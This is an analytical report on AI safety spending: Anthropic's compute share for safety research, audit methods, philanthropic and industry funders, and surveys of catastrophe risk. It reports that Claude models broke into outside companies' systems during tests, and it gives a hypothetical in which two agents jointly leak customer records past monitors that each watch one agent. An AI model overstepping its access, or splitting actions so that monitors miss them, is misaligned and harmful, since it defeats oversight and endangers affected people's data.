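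Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute for research in a week. If Soni is right, and AI agents direct 200 of those units, safety work gets 24 of the agents' 200 units and 36 (4.5 per cent) of the 800 that people direct, for a total of 60. If EconoTimes is right, agents direct 120 of the 1,000 units, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of those go to safety.

Anthropic's agents may do relatively more safety work because people still direct the largest training runs, which use much compute to make models more capable. If so, safety's share of AI-led research could fall as agents take over those runs.

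### Why the company calls the figures conservative

Anthropic counted alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety work, according to Infobae. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted its compute as capability work, which is why it calls the figures conservative. If such work used 5 per cent of research compute, splitting it evenly between the two categories would raise the safety share from 6 to 8.5 per cent.

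The rule still requires someone at Anthropic to judge which benefit is greater. A project that mainly improves safety but also somewhat improves the product would presumably count entirely as safety work, so the rule leaves some reason for suspicion.

Compute is also a poor measure of work that depends on people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warning that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. Suppose an interpretability team and a training team each spend $50 million a year on wages and compute. If the interpretability team spends $10 million of that on compute and the training team spends $45 million, safety gets half of the money but only 18 per cent of the compute. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but its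 compute figures don't show how many work on safety.

A single week may also be unrepresentative, because large training runs start and stop. If the company in the first example paused half of its capability research, safety's share would rise from 6 to about 11 per cent with no increase in safety research. Anthropic plans to publish its share regularly, which would help, but readers would need the amounts of compute as well as the percentages.

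### What the share is worth in dollars

Anthropic's filing for its planned stock-market listing allows a rough estimate. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than the company spent in the first half of the year.

Only some of this compute was for research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least 73 per cent therefore went to research, model development, free users and the company's own use of its models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that free users accounted for no more than $640 million of the $8.95 billion total for that half. That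 leaves at least 66 per cent for training, research and internal use.

Taking 73 per cent of $9.863 billion gives $7.2 billion, and 6 per cent of that is about $430 million for the quarter. This calculation makes four assumptions:

- The week in July was typical of the quarter.
- Paying customers accounted for the same share of spending as in the first half.
- Everything else was AI research and development.
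- Safety researchers' compute cost as much per unit as everyone else's.

The assumption about paying customers is doubtful. Anthropic attributed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. According to Tom's Hardware, the company buys such compute when demand exceeds its capacity, so much of the $5 billion may have gone to serving customers. The table shows how the result changes with the assumption about research.

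| Assumption about the third quarter | Research compute | Safety's 6 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The $5 billion of short-term compute served customers, and all the rest was research | $4.9 billion | $290 million |
| Research was 66 per cent of the total | $6.5 billion | $390 million |
| Research was 73 per cent of the total | $7.2 billion | $430 million |
| Research was the entire total | $9.9 billion | $590 million |

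The $430 million could be an underestimate, because the 73 per cent is a minimum. If the 6 per cent held throughout the quarter and prices were uniform, Anthropic spent at most $590 million on compute that it would classify as safety work. Total safety spending could be higher, since it includes wages and some of the mixed work that Anthropic counted under capability. The filing includes a separate commitment of $200 million to study AI's effects on economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

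At 73 per cent, safety research would use about 4.4 per cent of Anthropic's total compute. Applying the same percentages to the first half gives about $390 million for six months, so the quarterly cost of safety compute would have more than doubled while its share stayed the same. Higher prices explain part of that increase.

Anthropic may lose more in sales by using compute for safety than it pays for that compute. The company says customers want more compute than it has. In the first half it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. At that average, $430 million of compute could have supported nearly $3 billion of sales, although additional customers might well pay less than the average.

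### How outsiders could check such figures

Anthropic wants other labs to publish comparable measurements, but it acknowledges that no standard method exists. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose one with four steps:

1. **Log the workloads.** A company records every use of its compute in a database, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, who started the job and what code or data it used. Separate categories cover research, serving customers, internal use of models, and monitoring.
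2. **Classify them.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, estimates how much of its equipment was idle, and uses both AI and people to separate capability work from everything else.
3. **Publish the result.** A report, perhaps every two weeks, gives the shares, the method and the estimated error. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capability category, which the company picks at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.
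4. **Verify it.** An outside auditor checks the report.

A description of the random sample would make the percentages more informative. If it showed that many of the projects counted as safety work also improve the product, readers would have a reason to doubt the total, even without access to the database.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the format with invented figures:

| Use of compute | Illustrative share of all compute |
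|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output also helps train models | 2% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the other research were safety work, this company could truthfully report its safety share as 4 per cent of total compute, 8 per cent of total compute if it included the checks for misuse, or about 6 per cent of research compute. Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute.

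Figures are comparable only if companies also distinguish safety work from capability work in the same way. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's rule appears more generous, because it moves work into the capability category when the benefits to safety and capability are equal. Anthropic might therefore have to report less than 6 per cent under Dean and Larsen's definition.

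In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue for a strict definition that reasonable experts would apply in much the same way. They would rather label some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. These choices make sense for slowing AI development, but they would produce a poor measure of a company's commitment to safety.

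Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder. His economic model suggests that telling the two apart is worth some effort. In the model, a regulator must set the shares of compute for safety, capability and customers before knowing how safety research works. In the worst case tested under one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 5.9 percentage points higher than it would be under an informed regulator. Knowing whether safety research also advances capability would remove that gap, because safety research that does so delays new models less, which leaves room for more of it. The model assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at the start, so the size of the gap is only illustrative.

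Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first report the figures in the safety frameworks required by California's law SB 53, then move them into financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability, which would give companies a reason to report honestly. Auditors also need access. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements such as the compute share, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

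Even a good audit may be too imprecise to confirm a small safety share. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong incentives to mislead. An auditor could then confirm that a company had cut capability research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth. But if the error is 6 per cent of all compute, it is larger than the 4.4 per cent that Anthropic may be using for safety research.

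### What the research has produced

A share of compute measures effort, and some of Anthropic's published research gives a better idea of what that effort achieves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) tested, on older Claude models, whether alignment training carries over to situations very different from those in the training material. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test built around fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train models on stories of AI systems behaving well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

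The researchers also trained models directly on cases resembling the test. The models' scores improved, but their behaviour in separate audits did not. They had apparently learned to handle one kind of question without becoming more trustworthy in general. A lab that judged its alignment work by a single familiar test could therefore use a lot of compute to improve the score and very little to reduce the risk.

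The better result comes from experiments on older models, and models may misbehave differently in a fictional dilemma than during a long task with real tools. After publishing the research, Anthropic disclosed between July and September that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) concedes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

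Lindsey's update of 3 December also announced that the team will give priority in using its own resources to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Interpretability researchers had hoped to explain a model's mechanisms completely, as an engineer can explain a machine part by part, but this has proved difficult.

Its more promising tools translate a model's internal activity, which consists of huge lists of numbers, into ordinary text. A monitor can search the text for signs of trouble that do not appear in the model's answers. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence, and a fluent but wrong translation could mislead people.

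The change suggests that some of the earlier research was useful in different ways than the team had hoped. Monitors can reduce the risk from the next few models, but a complete account of how models work would have been useful for much longer, if it had been achievable. The 18-month horizon makes sense if very capable systems are close, as Anthropic believes they may be.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A monitor screened every action before it took place and blocked more than 21,000 that month, or about one in every 47,000 decisions. A separate system reviewed records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks, according to Mint. About 50 of the most serious cases a week reached human reviewers.

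These numbers show that the monitors operate on a large scale, but don't measure how much the monitors miss. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behaviour. Anthropic would need to test the monitors with planted misbehaviour to tell the difference.

### Should a safety-minded company build frontier AI?

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Some of the others want AI to advance faster, so the signatories probably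 do not agree on a remedy. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic's own publications support much of the factual part of this criticism. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that AI able to design its own successor could arrive before most institutions are ready. Yet by August Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" here means Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. thezvi concludes from the stock-market filing that self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

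The organisers also object to Anthropic's February change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more powerful models. The company dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show the risks were acceptable. It now publishes regular risk reports and a plan for future safety work, and its leaders can veto major advances in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the revised policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can rewrite it at any time.

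Anthropic has long defended its strategy by arguing that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not it does. It argues that a developer at the frontier can study the most capable models, show rivals that safeguards are practical, and have more influence on governments. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, quotes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". On this view, a pause by Anthropic alone would leave the frontier to less careful developers, so the company supports a slowdown only if the whole industry takes part.

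Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of decisions that included delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these decisions were costly to the company. None of them would appear in a compute share. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, although thezvi thinks circumstances forced several of them.

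Anthropic classified 6 per cent of its research compute as safety work, which means it used almost 16 units on other research for each unit on safety. Critics can reasonably say this is too much other research if the main purpose of building frontier models is to make them safe. Anthropic can reply that safety research generally needs less compute than training does, and that its researchers cannot begin without a frontier model to study.

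Needing a model to study does not by itself justify training one, since Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research examine frontier models without building them. But companies decide what these outsiders may see, and in September the institute temporarily lost early access to new models. Anthropic's researchers can study its models without another company's permission. If governments gave outsiders a legal right to comparable access, Anthropic would lose part of its case for competing at the frontier.

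Much also depends on whether Anthropic speeds up its rivals. If they would have advanced just as quickly without it, its presence adds a relatively cautious developer with little downside. If its models and revenue push others to invest more and release sooner, its safety research has to make up for the time the world loses. Anthropic's compute accounts cannot show which is the case, because that depends on what other companies would have done without it.

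People also disagree about how hard the safety problem is. thezvi argues that Anthropic looks good to people who think care and competent work can solve it, and inadequate to people who expect it to go well beyond the company's methods. Kutasov and colleagues' results give the optimists some support, because the effect of a fairly simple change in training carried over to an unfamiliar test. Lindsey's account is less encouraging, because the company already delegates much of its research to models whose good behaviour often does not extend beyond narrow contexts.

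## Foundations, joint industry funds and investors

Researchers who study AI safety outside governments and frontier labs depend mostly on a few charitable funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to the field in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for both curing diseases and protecting society from AI, but has granted only a small part of it. Funds that AI companies run together are far smaller. Investors have also put billions of dollars into companies that hope to profit from making AI safe.

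### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, along with global health and farm animal welfare. It gave more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The figures below, for AI and the neighbouring field of biosecurity, come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

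| Year | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million in part of the year |

These figures are all commitments, and researchers will receive part of the 2026 money in later years. Giving also varies a lot within a year. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

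Coefficient gives two reasons for the increase. Its grantmakers think AI powerful enough to transform society could arrive within a few years, which leaves little time for slow research. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready to use that money well. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient thinks money is worth more to them now than the same amount in two years. This is persuasive for a group that already knows whom it would hire, but less so for one that cannot find suitable people, and Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

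Money can partly solve a shortage of people. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries so that they can compete for staff. Some of the extra money then covers higher costs rather than more research. If a group's grants triple while the cost of each researcher rises by half, the group can employ only twice as many researchers.

The largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever approved is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. The $70 million or more for Redwood Research supports work on AI control. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, has already helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

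Other grants are meant to inform people or bring them into the field. Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI, will get $68 million over three years and plans to roughly triple its capacity. Governments and companies need to know how fast AI is improving to take precautions in time, although Epoch AI's work doesn't directly make models safer. Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, received an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

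Coefficient approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Quick decisions make sense if time is short, but they leave less chance to notice a weak plan. Coefficient also has little experience with grants this large. Most of its grants of more than $20 million for global catastrophic risks were made in 2026, so few of them can have produced results yet.

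Through its newest scheme, Project Tailwind, Coefficient is looking for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. It thinks many employees of frontier labs could achieve more by starting their own projects. Those who leave will be freer to criticise the companies and choose what they work on, but they will lose their everyday access to unreleased models.

### How much the main funders give

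A mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders gives the estimates below, many of which are best guesses from public information. The last column explains where each forecast comes from.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Agrees with Coefficient's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | A guess, which doubles the first half of the year |
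| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess from partial announcements |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A plan in a job advertisement, which may include other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The midpoint of a planned $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | A new fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A guess, because one total is unpublished |
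| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Doubles the first half of the year |

Coefficient provided more than 70 per cent of the 2025 total, even on its own narrower count of $351 million. If the guesses for 2026 are right, it would provide about 56 per cent of nearly $1.8 billion, and the field would depend less on one organisation. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation together account for a third of the 2026 total.

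Some money appears in the table twice. The first backers of Lightcone Commons include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz, whose money already appears under Coefficient. The Lightcone overlap cannot exceed $20 million, about 1 per cent of the total. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so its row includes money from donors who may also give through another fund in the table. Doubling Longview's half-year figure to estimate the full year could introduce a much larger error than the Lightcone overlap.

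These funders have different priorities. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic research, and its wider AI programme also funds work that makes AI more capable. Macroscopic focuses on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems. Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. A researcher whom one funder rejects may therefore find another, though probably one with much less to give than Coefficient.

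### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its wealth is mainly a 26 per cent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Until recently it gave away very little. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its commercial business. In 2024 it granted $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that about a quarter of that went to AI safety, with $1 million going to a joint industry fund and $950,000 to superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

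In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to two programmes, one for life sciences and curing diseases and the other for AI resilience. People often wrongly describe the whole sum as funding for AI safety. The foundation has not published how much each programme will get, and it set no deadline.

The following March, the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Taylor (2026) explains in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that this includes early spending from the $25 billion pledge, so adding the two sums would count some money twice. Even if the foundation spent $1 billion a year on health and resilience alone, it would need 25 years to fulfil that pledge.

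The foundation's main announcements in 2026 give a rough idea of its priorities. The figures come from Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), except for the jobs figure, which comes from The Insider's Russian-language report *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*.

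| Announced in 2026 | Area | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| April | Life sciences, beginning with Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| May | Workers and the economy | $250 million |
| June | AI resilience | Over $130 million, not yet final |
| September | Public data for health research | Over $125 million |
| October | 163 community organisations | $50 million |

These sums total about $655 million, of which AI resilience makes up a fifth and health about a third. The foundation may have approved other resilience grants since June without announcing them.

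The $130 million covers biological threats, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation has not said how much each will get. Some of the research on young people will study learning and human connection, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, but the real figure could be far from that.

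The digest's guess that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 is based on the $130 million plus an allowance for further grants. The foundation has never promised that amount for AI safety, but it has promised $250 million for workers and the economy, which will pay for research on the labour market, help for people who are losing their jobs, and ideas for sharing the gains from AI more fairly. The two figures are easy to confuse, especially since Zaremba describes the economic effects of AI as part of the wider resilience agenda, even though they have a separate programme.

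In September 2026 OpenAI, the company, committed a second $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber security tools, together with training and technical support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* lists water utilities, electricity grid operators and community banks among the organisations the commitment is meant to help. This support is separate from the foundation's grants.

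### Why resilience rather than alignment

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the foundation's resilience programme, writes that the company's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment only one part of the problem. He compares AI with fire and electricity, which burned cities and electrocuted bystanders before societies developed fire departments, building codes, insulated wires and independent testing laboratories. The foundation intends its money to create similar protections for AI.

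The comparison works well for many kinds of misuse. A city that has lost a district to fire can rebuild it with better materials, and a water company can learn from an attack on its neighbour. It works less well for loss of control, because people wrote building codes after fires that left most of society intact. If the first serious failure of a very capable AI system were irreversible, nobody could learn from it. Zaremba also acknowledges that societies took decades to make electricity safe, while he thinks there are only years to do the same for AI.

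In cyber defence, the foundation plans to concentrate on important organisations with few resources, because large companies can pay for their own protection. This is a good use of charity, since thousands of people may depend on a hospital or small utility that cannot afford a security team. In biology, the foundation favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air and protective equipment, so that nobody has to guess which disease an attacker might choose.

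The OpenAI Foundation's programme for model safety is at an earlier stage. Its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises for a "founding grantmaker" to find projects, investigate them and recommend grants to the board. The work is to include independent tests of models, industry standards, alignment and AI control. Grantees would receive AI resources as well as cash. According to the digest, the foundation had two staff working on AI safety grants, compared with about 70 at Coefficient. Without more people, the foundation would have to make very large grants or spend slowly.

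### Funds that companies share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Later that year, its members and several charitable donors set up the AI Safety Fund with over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation among the donors. The fund pays outside researchers to make frontier models less risky and to develop standard, independent ways of testing them.

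Competing companies would all benefit from a better test of whether a model can help make a weapon, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. A shared fund reduces that problem, and it can make the results easier to trust because no single company chose the researchers. But $10 million would be a small amount for four of the richest companies in technology even if they had paid all of it themselves, without the donors. The fund's first manager, a non-profit called the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the forum has announced the latest grants itself.

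Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and other funders are offering another $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Developers mostly test one model at a time. Multi-agent safety researchers study whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a group, and how to detect failures that no single agent caused.

Suppose one agent copies a company's customer records into a backup folder, as instructed. A second agent, belonging to a supplier, is allowed to send that folder's contents to an outside server. Each action looks harmless to a monitor that watches only one agent, but together they leak the records. Agents might also keep prices high by responding to one another, without being told to collude. Or one agent's mistake might spread because the others treat its output as reliable.

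Testing every combination of agents is impossible. A group of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs, and the roughly 30,000 agents working on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026 would form about 450 million pairs. Researchers therefore need general findings, such as which communication rules keep errors from spreading, or which few measurements show that a whole group is going wrong. A joint fund suits this problem because agents from different companies will interact, and no company can study its rivals' agents as thoroughly as its own.

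Nvidia has promised British researchers computing worth $50 million a year. At that stated value, one year of the pledge is worth more than the whole first round of the Alignment Project. But Nvidia gains if more researchers depend on its chips. Compute is also useful for almost any AI research, so the pledge counts as safety spending only to the extent that researchers use it for safety.

### Investing in safety for profit

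Some companies have sold shares to fund work whose stated aim is to make AI safe. Unlike charities, the investors who buy these shares hope they will rise in value. Two of the companies, Safe Superintelligence and Goodfire, expect to earn the money back in very different ways.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. That $3 billion is more than the charitable funders in the table expect to give in 2026 combined. The founders said the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and argued that this would protect the work from commercial pressure.

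Investors in Safe Superintelligence are betting that it will build superintelligence. Until it has a product, they can profit only by selling their shares for more than they paid. The eventual return would come from owning part of a company with the most valuable technology in the world. The company's founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $3 billion pays for safety rather than capability research. Counting all of it as safety spending would fit the company's stated purpose but badly distort any total.

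Goodfire works on interpretability, aiming to make models understandable enough for people to correct them deliberately. It can earn money by selling tools and expertise to companies that build or use AI. It raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The second round was almost as large as Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

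According to thezvi, Goodfire's researchers use the company's own platform at OpenAI to monitor training runs and look for faults. A developer that finds a fault early can save an expensive training run, and the same method might reveal that a model is learning to deceive. Such work can serve both safety and profit, but the two goals diverge when a discovery would mainly protect the public and no customer has a reason to pay for it.

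Goodfire's work at OpenAI also creates a possible conflict of interest. It is one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, but it hopes to sell its platform to frontier labs and so has a commercial reason not to embarrass one of them. It also has a reason to be accurate, since a tool that misses serious faults would soon lose customers. Goodfire's published findings will be easier to trust if other researchers can check them.

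### Do the funders' ties to AI companies matter?

Many of the field's funders have owned stakes in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, also invested. The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer tie, because its ability to make grants depends on the value of OpenAI's shares. It controls the company, the two boards are almost identical, and Bret Taylor chairs both, although the foundation describes itself as a separate charity.

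Critics worry that such funders will favour research that makes AI development easier to continue and neglect work that might slow it down. This can happen without any orders from a funder, because researchers know who may renew their grants and can avoid subjects that would annoy the funder. Unfunded projects leave no trace, so bias in the choice of subjects is much harder to detect than interference with a finished report.

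The foundation's grant to SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological threats, pays for a system that gives early warning of new pathogens. Another division of SecureBio assesses whether AI models, including OpenAI's, could help someone cause an outbreak. SecureBio's *building a three day early warning* states that the grant will not influence what it says about any company's models, and that the foundation agrees. The foundation also asked to see SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough. This protects the evaluations from direct control, but SecureBio still has an incentive to please the foundation because its leaders may want another grant when this one ends.

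OpenAI gave a similar assurance about its contribution to the Alignment Project, saying that its money does not affect how the fund selects projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That is believable, since the British institute already had a selection process and many other backers. OpenAI's grants to think tanks deserve closer attention, because the company chose the recipients itself. They include the American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation, according to Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. Such groups advise politicians on laws that could affect OpenAI. Because their politics differ, the company was probably not buying a single opinion, but all of them now have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

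Defenders of these funders can point out that people who understand AI well enough to fear it have often worked in the industry or invested in it early. Excluding their money would leave the field with much less funding, and governments have not offered to replace it. Some of these funders also support work that AI companies dislike. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic but pays for efforts to restrict AI. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which has called for stronger government powers over AI companies, and it supports Redwood, which found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

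These examples are good evidence against the claim that investors in AI simply buy silence, but weaker evidence about their priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, expects to grant about $30 million in 2026. That is less than 2 per cent of the total in the table, and only some of it is for restrictions on AI. The OpenAI Foundation's four subjects within resilience do not include slowing AI down. Leaving that out suits OpenAI, though a sincere funder who thought a slowdown impossible might do the same.

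People with the right knowledge are also scarce, so some hold several roles at once. In 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, later founded his own research group, and advises CAISI, the American testing office. His appointment gives the committee an expert who takes catastrophic risks seriously. But to avoid a conflict of interest, he will withdraw from all of CAISI's model evaluations, so the office will lose his help with its main task.

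Funders' ties to AI companies will probably grow stronger. Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy, presumably much of it from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. A funder can limit the influence of these ties by making long grants that it cannot easily withdraw, publishing what it funds, and letting outsiders choose some of the projects. Coefficient already publishes many of its grants and has begun making large, multi-year ones. The OpenAI Foundation could start by publishing its resilience grants.

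## How likely people think an AI catastrophe is

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from almost zero to almost certain. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one question about human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16 per cent. Trained forecasters have tended to give lower figures, and some safety researchers at frontier labs give higher ones. These estimates affect how much spending seems justified, since a programme that looks wasteful at a risk of one in 1,000 may look well worth its cost at one in ten.

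### Surveys and forecasting panels

The largest survey, in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that each participant answered one of three similar questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another set a limit of 100 years, and the third asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

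A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, had brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on a particular threat. Others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions but usually no special knowledge of AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

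The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for what would happen if AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

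For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk in a three-round survey in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts read one another's anonymous reasons and could change their answers. The table gives the result for the risk they considered most severe, AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median | Mean |
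|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, first question | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 survey, question about control | AI researchers | The same, through inability to control AI | No limit | 10% | – |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% | – |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.4% | – |
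| 2026 panel, slow progress | Experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% | – |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | Experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 10% | – |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | By late 2030 | – | 21.5% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on people's estimates. Extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate was twice as high among the researchers asked about loss of control. The organisers had divided one large group of researchers between the two versions, so a difference between the respondents is not the most likely explanation. It is more likely that naming a specific cause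 made extinction easier to imagine.

Estimates depend even more on the severity of the outcome. The 2026 panel also considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought there was a 62 per cent chance of such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. The experts' median estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. Depending on the definition of disaster, the panel's forecasts could support a claim that experts expect an AI disaster or that they consider one very unlikely.

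Deaths are also an incomplete measure of catastrophe. If AI systems permanently took power from people but kept most of them alive, the researchers in the 2023 survey could count that as one, but the panel's definition would exclude it.

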